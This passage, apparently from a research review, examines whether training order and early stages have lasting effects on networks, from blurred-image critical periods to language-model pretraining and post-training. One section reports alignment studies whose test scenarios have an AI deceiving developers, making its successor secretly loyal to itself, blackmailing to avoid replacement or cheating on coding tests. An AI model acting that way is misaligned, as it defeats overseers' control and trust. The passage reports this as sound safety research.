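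The groups can share the same data in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning they can share only the starting situations, the number of attempts and the number of updates, because each robot generates its own experience. Differences in that experience are part of the effect under study. The experimenter can find out how much they contribute by training a fresh network on each group's stored experience, as Nikishin and colleagues did.

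Each seed should supply one robot to every group, with the same initial parameters. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) used this pairing with small image classifiers. Two identical networks learned two sets of handwritten digits in opposite orders, then both trained on all the digits, seeing the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu compared the networks at intervals during the first 10,000 updates of this shared stage, and continued to 50,000 in a smaller set of runs.

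The *order effect* after K updates of the common stage is the average difference within these pairs:

$$E(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big[y_s^{\text{rough first}}(K) - y_s^{\text{fine first}}(K)\Big]$$

Here y is a robot's score on a measure such as speed, and n is the number of seeds. The order effect means little until the experimenter compares it with the spread among robots that had the same order. Suppose that spread has a standard deviation of 5 points. Two robots, one from each order, will then differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time, even if order has no effect. With ten robots per order, an average gap of 7 points or more would arise by chance less than once in 500 experiments.

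*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports training a model with the last two stages in both orders. The gap between the two resulting models was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread from repeating one stage with different seeds. But the researchers ran each order only once and estimated the spread from three seeds, so they concluded only that the two models were clearly different, not that order was the cause.

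Averages can also miss an effect. If one order produces ten mediocre walkers and the other produces five excellent ones and five that stand still, the averages may be equal. The experimenter should therefore plot every run and also measure how often two robots respond differently to the same test situation:

$$X(K) = D_{\text{opposite orders}}(K) - D_{\text{same order}}(K)$$

D is the share of situations in which the two robots in a pair respond differently, averaged over pairs. If D is 3% both for pairs trained in opposite orders and for pairs trained in the same order with new random choices, order has added nothing. The two kinds of pair should otherwise be alike, so if the opposite-order robots share initial parameters, the same-order robots should share them too and differ only in their later random choices. Mutlu reports no same-order pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement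 between those networks was due to order.

The experimenter then plots the order effect against K. A simple curve to fit is

$$E(K) = E_\infty + (E_0 - E_\infty)\,2^{-K/h}$$

E₀ is the gap when the common stage begins, E<sub>∞</sub> is the gap that would remain after unlimited training, and h is the number of updates in which the temporary part halves. Suppose the gap starts at 16 points. If 6 points are permanent and the rest halves every 500 updates, the gap after 2,000 updates is 6.6 points. If the whole gap is temporary and halves every 1,600 updates, it is 6.7 points, which is almost impossible to distinguish from 6.6. After 8,000 updates, the partly permanent gap would be 6.0 points and the temporary one 0.5. An experiment can show whether the gap still exceeds chance variation after as much further training as anyone would realistically do, but no finite experiment can prove that the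 gap is permanent.

Copies taken during training can show when the outcome became settled. The experimenter copies a robot at some point, continues training the copies with different random choices, and checks whether they end up alike. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) used this method and concluded that a network's final *basin*, the region of parameter settings where it ends up, is fixed within the first 1–10% of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, similarly found that tiny changes reliably make runs diverge at the start of training and that this sensitivity soon fades. But networks in different basins can still behave alike, so for a reward schedule the copies' behaviour matters more than their parameters.

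### Other explanations for an order effect

An order effect alone doesn't show that the early stage decides the outcome. Robots that have just finished the rough stage will be fast and jerky, while those that have just finished the fine stage will be smoother or may not move at all. Without a common final stage, this recency effect can account for the whole result. If the rough-first robots are faster and jerkier after the common stage, their first stage has had the more lasting effect. If the fine-first robots are, the gap is probably left over from the rough stage they finished just before the common stage, and more training may well close the gap.

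Learning-rate decay can make the first stage look more important than it is. If the rate falls linearly to zero over two equal stages, the first stage receives 75% of the total step size. Each stage should therefore have the same learning-rate schedule. In the common stage, measuring one run at several points while its rate falls mixes the effect of the stage's length with the effect of its step sizes. To avoid this, the rate should stay constant, or each length K should have a separate run with its own decay.

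The optimiser's state can also carry the effects of early stages into later ones. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes to Adam's running averages affected later training about as much as small changes to the model's parameters. Mutlu reset the optimiser at the start of the common stage, which rules out its earlier state as an explanation for later differences. Running the experiment with and without a reset would show how much of the order effect comes from that state.

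Groups may also differ in how much they have trained. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained a language model with DPO by two routes to the same final β, which Pollanen treats as the strength of preference training. One route was 200 steps at 0.01. The other was 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01, and led to worse scores on logic questions in a comparison of five seeds. Pollanen interprets this as lasting damage from the higher setting. But the second route had twice as many steps, and 400 steps at 0.01 might have lowered scores as much.

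Equal steps don't guarantee equal learning either. A robot that starts with the fine stage may spend all of it standing still, while one that starts with the rough stage learns to walk halfway through and spends the rest improving. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that language models given the same text in different orders passed through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Researchers who compare such models at a fixed step could mistake a delay for a lasting difference. To check, they can shift one group's learning curve along the time axis and see whether it matches the other's.

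Another approach is to compare models once they perform equally well. Mutlu compared each pair of networks at the earliest point where both scored at least 97% and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. This makes comparing their internal features fairer, but it can hide an effect of order on performance. Four of Mutlu's 20 pairs did not meet this criterion within 10,000 updates, and order may have mattered most in those pairs. Experimenters should also report results for all pairs at fixed times.

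Equal scores don't show that two training histories produced the same model, because the models may still behave differently. In one test by Liu, Xie and colleagues, changing a language model's weights by about one part in 100,000 partway through training altered 28 of the 200 answers it gave after further training, yet its accuracy was 56.0% either way. The same change made later in training altered none. A large number of changed answers is therefore evidence of an order effect only if it exceeds what a trivial change would cause.

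The tests should include situations that neither stage contained, such as a slippery floor for the robots, because path dependence may appear only there. They should also include a new task, since a network can lose some ability to learn without any change in its current behaviour. Adding measures makes a chance difference more likely. If order has no effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The experimenter should therefore choose the main measure and the length of the common stage in advance.

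### What each hypothesis predicts

More than one of these hypotheses can be true of the same robots. For example, an early stage might determine how they walk and also slow their later learning.

| Hypothesis | Gap between the two orders as the common stage lengthens | Other results to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The first stage decides the outcome | Levels off well above chance variation | Robots keep the habits of their first stage, and their behaviour at the end of it predicts their final behaviour |
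| The most recent stage dominates | Starts large and shrinks to chance variation | At first, robots resemble the stage they have just finished |
| A rough stage helps, but its position doesn't matter | Shrinks to chance variation | Both orders, and probably the mixed group, stay ahead of the fine-only group |
| Order changes only the speed of learning | Closes once the slower group catches up | Shifting one learning curve in time makes it match the other |
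| Chance picks among several outcomes | Never exceeds chance variation | The same clusters appear in every group, in similar proportions |
| Only the total training matters | Never exceeds chance variation | The mixed group matches both orders, including in unfamiliar situations |
| An early stage damages later learning | May close on the original task | One group learns a new task more slowly, even from the same data |

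## What have experiments on small networks and agents found?

Early training can have lasting effects on small networks, but the size of these effects depends on what the network learned early and how it is trained later. Several experiments found the effects inside the network or in its answers to particular questions, while average performance was nearly the same.

### Blurred images at the start

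Children with cataracts may never see well if surgeons operate too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They first trained it for a number of epochs on blurred images, made by shrinking each image from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging it again. They then trained it on sharp images for 160 epochs, as many as a control network trained without blurred images.

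If the blur lasted more than 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much worse than the control, with up to three times as many errors. When they blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point, the damage peaked at around epoch 30, while the network was learning fastest. Later blur did little or no harm. They called the sensitive window a *critical learning period*.

Networks that began training with upside-down images or scrambled labels soon recovered. Even starting with random noise in place of images did less harm than starting with blurred images, probably because a network trained on blur learns to do without fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the output depended on the connections in each layer. The middle layers mattered most in normal training, but after a long period of blur the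 top layer mattered most, and this hardly changed when training switched to sharp images.

Deeper networks suffered more. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found the same in networks that combine two sensors.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage from blur and then removed nearly all of it by resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the blur ended. Without the reset, the rate falls by 3% every epoch, including the blurred ones, so it is down to 16% of its starting value after 60 blurred epochs and 1.4% after 140. The network then trains on as many sharp images as the control but takes much smaller steps. The same reset completely closed the gap left by a warm start on 1,000 images.

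Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the learning rate isn't the whole explanation. But much of the damage that looked permanent evidently persisted because the later stage of training couldn't change the network enough to correct it. Pawlak also found a kind of damage that is easier to miss. If only some classes had blurred images at the start, the network later confused those classes with others, although its overall accuracy remained high. Changing the learning rate was less effective against this.

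Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a shorter window and a smaller effect in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, a study of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Leaving Mixup out for the first 15 of 500 epochs raised accuracy from 79.87% to 80.18%, with 11 runs of each kind. Leaving it out for 20 epochs later in training made no difference, but leaving it out for the first 25 epochs lowered accuracy by 3 points. That reversal is suspiciously abrupt. Switching Mixup on sometimes made training unstable, so a few failed runs may be responsible.

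*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes finding the critical period during training by tracking an estimate of how well the network generalises. Developers could then use less computing power by training on fewer examples after the period ends.

### One changed weight

Kwok and colleagues copied an image classifier partway through training, added a little noise to the copy's weights, and trained both networks on the same images in the same order. They also fixed every other random choice, so any difference at the end came from the noise.

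To see whether the two networks had ended in the same basin, they measured the training loss ℓ along the straight line between the final weights θ and θ′. The *barrier* is the largest rise above what the two ends would predict:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

With no barrier, a network halfway between the two would work about as well as either. A high barrier means it would work much worse, so the two have settled in different regions.

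At the start of training, noise at 0.01% of the weights' initial scale reliably led to a high barrier, and even changing a single weight was enough. After 0.5% of training, the same noise had much less effect, and halfway through, only noise at about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive, but combining them did not remove the effect.

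Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same thing if their units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the units to match, but the barriers did not fall, and the networks' internal features also differed. Both networks still performed about equally well, so the early nudge affected which good solution training found, but not whether it found one. Nobody could predict where a particular nudge would lead, so the experimenters could not use it to control the result, as a reward schedule would need to do.

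### Opposite orders, then the same training

Mutlu tested what remains of a deliberate difference in history. In the pairs described earlier, one network learned the digits 0–4 before 5–9, its twin did the reverse, and both then trained on all ten. Mutlu compared their features with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 when two layers represent the relations among a set of images in the same way. The history score averages this over two layers and subtracts the result from 1:

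$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{CKA}_{\text{conv2}} + \text{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2}$$

Sixteen of the 20 pairs came to match in accuracy. At that point their history scores averaged 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for 3.1% of images. Longer shared training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, the score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to show that the score was growing, but it clearly wasn't shrinking towards zero. By the end, the networks in a pair differed in accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points but still disagreed on 2.9% of images.

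After 10,000 updates, each network got about 1.5% of test digits wrong, and the two networks in each pair disagreed on 2.7%, so most of their mistakes must have been on different digits.

The features were about equally useful, however. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new output layer on each one's features. With 500 examples of each digit, accuracies for the two training histories were within 0.09 points of each other. With 50 examples, history had a slight effect, and the networks that had started with 0–4 were ahead by 0.58 points.

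A second version used upright digits in one early stage and rotated ones in the other, so that both stages had the same ten classes. The score was similar, at 0.162. The networks' units output zero and stop learning whenever their input is negative, so another test gave them a small slope for negative inputs. The score after 50,000 updates was then 0.115, down from 0.155. It fell in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

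The history score is hard to interpret without same-order pairs for comparison. If changing one weight can lead otherwise identical networks to different solutions, 20 epochs on different digits will almost certainly do so too. The score may therefore reflect the divergence that even a small change can cause, and have little to do with which digits came first.

### Reversing the reward

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) changed the reward itself and tried both orders. Their small networks choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The "human" environment rewards one or the other depending on the situation, and in some situations it always rewards obeying the rule. The "sandbox" always rewards completing the task. One group of networks trained for about 139 rounds of each situation in the human environment, then 21 in the sandbox. Another trained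 for 14 rounds in the sandbox, then 139 in the human environment. The researchers measured how often a network broke a rule that the human environment always rewarded obeying.

The results depended on whether the networks kept training on old experience. One kind of network learned to predict which choice the environment would reward. Versions that replayed their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after training in the first order and about 10% after training in the second. Versions that trained only on the newest experience broke it over 97% of the time after three or four rounds in the sandbox. In the opposite order, they unlearned the sandbox behavior just as fast.

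The networks with replay broke the rule at rates close to the sandbox's share of all rounds, which was 13% in the first order and 9% in the second. Their behaviour reflected their whole experience, whichever part came first, while the networks without replay followed the latest part. Neither result supports the idea that the first stage decides the outcome. These networks also learned in every round which choice would have earned the reward, so they could not get stuck by avoiding one of them.

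A second kind of network learned only to repeat its own rewarded choices. With full replay, it still obeyed the rule every time after 21 rounds in the sandbox, whereas without replay it always chose the task after ten rounds. The network with replay may also have been responding to all its past experience, in which obeying the rule had earned the reward far more often, or it may have stopped trying the task.

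Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* that agents can get stuck when they learn only from what they do. Their agent chooses one of two branches, then has to reproduce the values of two of three features. Its network has only two dimensions to store all three, so some features must overlap. On the worse branch, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so an agent that nearly always goes there can safely store both in the same direction. On the better branch they do occur together, and the overlap causes errors.

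In one worked example, an agent adapted to the worse branch earns 0 there. On the better branch it would earn −0.5 with its current features and 0.5 once they adapted. Each update is based on what the agent earns with its current features, so the updates favour staying on the worse branch. In the idealised version, where the features are always the best ones for the agent's current behaviour, an agent that starts by choosing the better branch less than about 44% of the time ends up never choosing it, while one that starts above that threshold ends up always choosing it.

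Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on this task with a standard policy-gradient method. Of the 100 agents that initially preferred the worse branch, four ended up favouring the better one, compared with all 100 that initially preferred the better branch. This trap differs from the one in which an agent tries an action too rarely to learn about it, because training kept supplying experience of both branches. When the agents had 64 dimensions to store the features, all of them ended up favouring the better branch. The experimenters set the initial preferences directly, but an early reward could produce the same preferences.

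Temporary help could also have lasting benefits. In a longer version of the task, agents had to complete four stages in order, and those with two dimensions rarely got far. Shi and colleagues temporarily let some of them start episodes at any stage, then went back to starting them at the first. In all 20 comparisons, these agents finished with higher returns than copies that had always started at the first stage.

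### Inventing a code from reward

The result most relevant to reward schedules comes from *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026). A network called the speaker sees a few examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid, such as rotating it or changing one colour to another. It sends eight symbols, with no assigned meanings, to a second network, the executor, which has to apply the rule to a new grid without ever seeing the examples. The speaker learns by sending four messages for the same examples and comparing their rewards, much as in GRPO.

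Each rule combined up to three of 30 basic operations. Staged training began with single operations, then added pairs and finally triples. Joint training used the full mixture from the start, and reversed training put pairs before single operations. By the stricter usage, these are curricula. The test used triples that no training rule duplicated, even after rotating the grids or swapping colours, and the networks had to get the whole grid right.

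They solved 15.8% of these tests with staged training, 3.2% with reversed training and 2.3% with joint training. The difference between staged and joint training is statistically significant (p = 0.0003, with eight staged runs and six joint runs). The joint runs did worse even though they practised triples throughout and spent the last 12,000 of 32,000 steps on the same mixture as the staged runs.

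Capone also trained the same system by passing the executor's error gradients back through the symbols to the speaker. The success rate was between 18.4% and 19.3% in all three orders, so order mattered only when the speaker had to learn from reward alone.

Under joint training, the speaker came to send nearly the same message whatever rule it saw, which may explain why it did worse. Once messages carry no information, the executor learns to ignore them, so changing the message no longer affects the reward and the speaker gets no training signal to change it. Staged training avoids this because it starts with a few dozen simple rules, where a constant message does measurably worse than an informative one. The two networks therefore share a working code before the harder rules are introduced. Gradients also avoid the problem because they carry information about how the message should change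 to help the executor.

If this explanation is right, joint training should also work when something other than staging prevents the collapse. Capone added a term to the speaker's objective that favours messages that vary with the examples, and joint training rose to 15.0%. Given Pawlak's results, the staged runs could have done better because they restarted their learning rate at every stage, but with the added term joint training nearly matched them without staging. Giving the speaker separate credit for each symbol did not help, and neither did extra practice on single operations.

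The early stage was therefore one way to keep the networks' code from collapsing, and adding a term to the objective worked about as well. With a different set of 17 operations, the code never collapsed and the order of training made almost no difference. Capone tried four ways of predicting which sets of rules would lead to collapse, and all failed. In a small trial with a pretrained language model, staging did not prevent the collapse, but the extra term usually did.

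### Different routes to the same features

Some differences in training history affect how a network stores a solution more than they affect what it learns. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that improved steadily with networks that *grokked*, meaning they memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers used the same data for both and changed the scale of the initial weights.

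In one task, the networks had to tell ordered from disordered patterns on a grid of tiny magnets. Both kinds of network learned to compute the pattern's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. The other task was to add numbers, with sums wrapping around at 113, and both kinds represented the numbers as waves.

In the addition task, however, some of the steadily trained networks stored these features far more compactly. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%. That network also had ten times the usual weight decay, so the learning route wasn't the only difference. The advantage disappeared with larger batches and did not appear in the magnet task. The experiment also varied the starting weights rather than the order of training. It is better evidence that different routes can lead to the same features than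 that the route matters much.

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) found that, in one case, the order of the examples determined whether a network learned the general rule. The task was again arithmetic with numbers that wrap around, this time at 9,973, and the network trained on only 0.3% of the possible questions. With two fixed orderings of the examples, it reached 99.5% accuracy on new questions within 487 and 659 epochs. With the same examples shuffled, its accuracy was still 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. The fixed orderings were used throughout training, so the result shows that order can matter a great deal, but not that order early in training matters most.

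### How much do seeds agree?

Runs that differ only in their seed mostly reach similar average performance, which suggests that training is not generally fragile. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports training one image classifier with 500 seeds. The accuracies formed a single narrow peak, though two runs could easily differ by half a percentage point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that such differences are mostly luck with the particular test images. When it picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images, those runs were only 0.02% better than average on the other half.

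Other properties vary more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found large differences between seeds in how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%, so some seeds really did produce more robust networks. On another dataset the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

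As with the two-door corridor, runs with different seeds can agree closely even when changing the stages has a large effect. Capone's eight staged runs had a standard error of only 0.4 points, but mixing the stages together cut success to about a seventh.

Small language models are similarly consistent across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and finds training largely stable, with a few exceptions. The circuits inside these models also tend to form at predictable points in training. An *induction head* continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared earlier in a text, it helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when these heads appear, based on the batch size and the length of the texts, and it held across three seeds.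 In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), models trained from four seeds developed the same large-scale internal structure, although one part developed differently in two of them.

The same kind of circuit can form at a similar time in different training runs but in a different part of the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads that attend to the previous word appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 across seeds, but their position in the network varied considerably. The initial weights can influence where a circuit forms. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, which has three possible induction circuits, and found that enlarging one part of the initial weights tended to make a particular circuit dominant.

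Early circuits don't always last, either. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied three models with about a billion parameters each and found that most of the heads in the final circuits had appeared within about the first 1% of training. But some other induction heads were strong then and later dropped out, so an early survey would have found some circuits that the finished model no longer used.

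## Do early stages decide how a language model turns out?

Text used to train a language model before post-training can still affect its behaviour afterwards, but no experiment so far shows that the earliest stage decides the outcome. When researchers have varied the timing of training data, adding it late has usually had at least as much effect as adding it early. Some results look contradictory because some experiments tested answers to questions much like the training text, while others tested behaviour in realistic tasks or the model's response to further training.

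### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a language model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes the model behave badly too. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed an AI in a high-stakes situation taking a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, while the other's showed the AI considering the harmful action but doing the right thing.

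Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations behind the first column of figures but not those behind the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
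|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

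This is good evidence that pretraining can still matter after post-training, but much weaker evidence that the *early* part of pretraining matters, because the good examples continued to the end. Tice and colleagues also trained a model that saw the good examples only after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. It saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that had good examples throughout, yet after post-training it made the harmful choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model.

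Unexpectedly, the model that had read harmful examples throughout pretraining made *fewer* harmful choices after post-training than the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read many examples of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it. But some versions that read the harmful examples only late ended up worse than the ordinary model, so the same documents could help or hurt depending on when the model read them.

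Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind. Their error bars come from eight wordings of the test prompt, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. Their post-training also did little to counter what the models had learned from the documents. Its safety data mostly covered requests for dangerous or toxic material, while the test was about deception and power-seeking.

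### The same stories before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI. Another trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

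On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. But the differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three made far fewer harmful choices. The differences were even smaller on the questions that the documents hadn't covered.

The pattern did not hold in seven chat tests. The models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good documents did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the third model on every chat test, so OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment, good or bad, may have made the subject more salient. In agent tests, which included coding tasks that a model could pass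 only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found a gap on the same questions, and Tice and colleagues ran no realistic chat or agent tests. OpenAI's three models differed on one kind of test and hardly at all on another. Model size and the amount of text can't explain that contrast, because both kinds of test used the same models. A more likely explanation is that the documents taught the models what AI characters do in short written dilemmas, and that this didn't carry over to other settings.

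It is harder to tell whether the lesson never carried over or reinforcement learning erased it. Scores on six of the seven chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, which fits OpenAI's view that this later training outweighed the documents.

Differences in size and dose could still explain why the gap on the shared questions was smaller. OpenAI doesn't give the length of its pretraining, but if it was 5 trillion tokens, the documents made up about 0.007%, compared with about 0.09% for the late dose in the other study. OpenAI's models also reasoned before they answered, which could have changed their initial inclination.

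### The last text before fine-tuning

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the text used at the end of pretraining. They took a billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two of the sources were ordinary web text with different filters. The others were mathematical text, synthetic educational text, prose about how AI should behave, and safety text, in which harmful requests came with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

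Every copy then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the web-text and safety-text copies were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. If anything, the safety-text copy refused slightly less.

The difference appeared in the next stage, DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness. Lu and colleagues measured the *erosion* of refusal, which is the refusal rate R before this stage minus the rate after it:

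$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{DPO}}$$

| Set of harmful requests | Points lost, web text | Points lost, safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The average difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds. Those seeds covered fine-tuning, DPO and testing, so they don't show how much repeating the 500-million-token stage would change the result.

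Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. When the two copies learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers with GRPO, both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. Neither DPO nor GRPO was aimed at safety here, so the loss of refusal was a side effect.

The safety text probably did more than teach stock refusal phrases, because the prose about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language but gave no consistent protection. Synthetic educational text unrelated to safety gave some protection.

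To test timing, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders, then gave both the same fine-tuning and DPO. The copy trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal across the three sets. The copy trained on it first lost 35.9, about as much as copies trained only on web text, so half a billion tokens of web text were enough to remove the protection. The order still mattered after two identical later stages, but the more recent text had more influence.

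The effect also depended on the amount of safety text relative to the model's earlier training. At 49 billion tokens, the safety text was about 1% of earlier training and preserved 9.1 points of refusal, by a slightly different count. At 504 billion tokens it was 0.1% and preserved 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. At 4 trillion tokens it was 0.0125% and preserved about 0.5 points. Using less safety text at 49 billion tokens weakened the effect in much the same way, so adding the text later in training was probably not the main reason for the decline. If the proportion determines the effect, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the full effect.

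The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and according to a separate classifier, the two copies' answers differed little in harmfulness. The safety-text copy remained more ready to refuse in general, but it did not clearly get better at judging when refusal was right.

Starting early may matter more for specialised knowledge. Lu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which including a small share of specialised text in pretraining, such as 1–2%, changed the results of later fine-tuning. A model pretrained on a little of this text, mixed with other text, needs less fine-tuning on it later, so it has less opportunity to memorise the examples or forget other things. If the collection of documents is very small, however, including it in pretraining means repeating it so often that the model may memorise it anyway. Because the model also trains on the specialised text during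 fine-tuning, a benefit from including it earlier doesn't show that the early stage matters more than the late one.

### Opinions and the order of post-training

Post-training also happens in a sequence of stages, and researchers have studied the effect of that order by tracking models' opinions, because later data can easily push them in either direction. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during post-training. Another model classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

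Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, even with datasets that were not meant to teach opinions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration within the first 9% of fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its neutrality hardly changed and its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

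Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training (PPO, SimPO and DPO) with standard data and concluded that these rarely changed the stances that fine-tuning had set. But in their results on climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO. DPO changed support by only 1 point, though it shifted about 10 points from neutral to opposed.

One reason the stances sometimes lasted is that the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets usually took the same position and differed in style, so training on them did little to change the model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only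 part of the way towards opposition, which the fine-tuned model had rarely expressed. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. With a weaker penalty, the model moved further. The earlier stage therefore restrained later training, but how much depended on the data and the method.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions more tightly. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers, and scored a model by

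$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

where the two counts are the questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican majority's answer. A score of 0.5 is even-handed. With supervised fine-tuning they produced 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, with scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tried to change them.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the effect of the starting point. Every version became even-handed when somewhere between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. DPO removed much less of that effect, since balanced data left each version close to where it had begun, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become even-handed. When GRPO was one of the later stages, some versions never became even-handed, whatever the data, probably because their answers varied too little for GRPO to learn from.

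The order of DPO and GRPO also mattered. Versions trained with DPO and then GRPO kept the most of their starting preference. But all the three-stage versions used the same partisan mix in their first two stages, before the attempt to change their preference. Some of the extra persistence may come from that additional partisan training.

In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues used balanced data in every stage except the last. Models that finished with DPO exaggerated the imbalance in the last dataset more than models that finished with GRPO. The order of the stages determined which method taught the partisan answers, so the result provides little evidence about whether the effects of early stages persist.

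Their best evidence of lasting history comes from models that ended up with the same leaning by different routes. Liu and colleagues tried to make three-stage models switch to the other party's answers, either by an instruction in the prompt or by further fine-tuning. All the models in this table finished with a Democratic leaning:

| Leaning after the first stage | Answers switched by the prompt | Answers switched by fine-tuning |
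|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

Models that began as Republican and were converted to Democratic were the easiest to reverse with fine-tuning but the hardest to shift with a prompt. Any score above 0.6 counted as Democratic, so the converted models may have had a weaker leaning than the others. That could explain why fine-tuning reversed them so easily, but a weaker leaning should also have made them easier to shift with a prompt.

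### Equal scores before reinforcement learning

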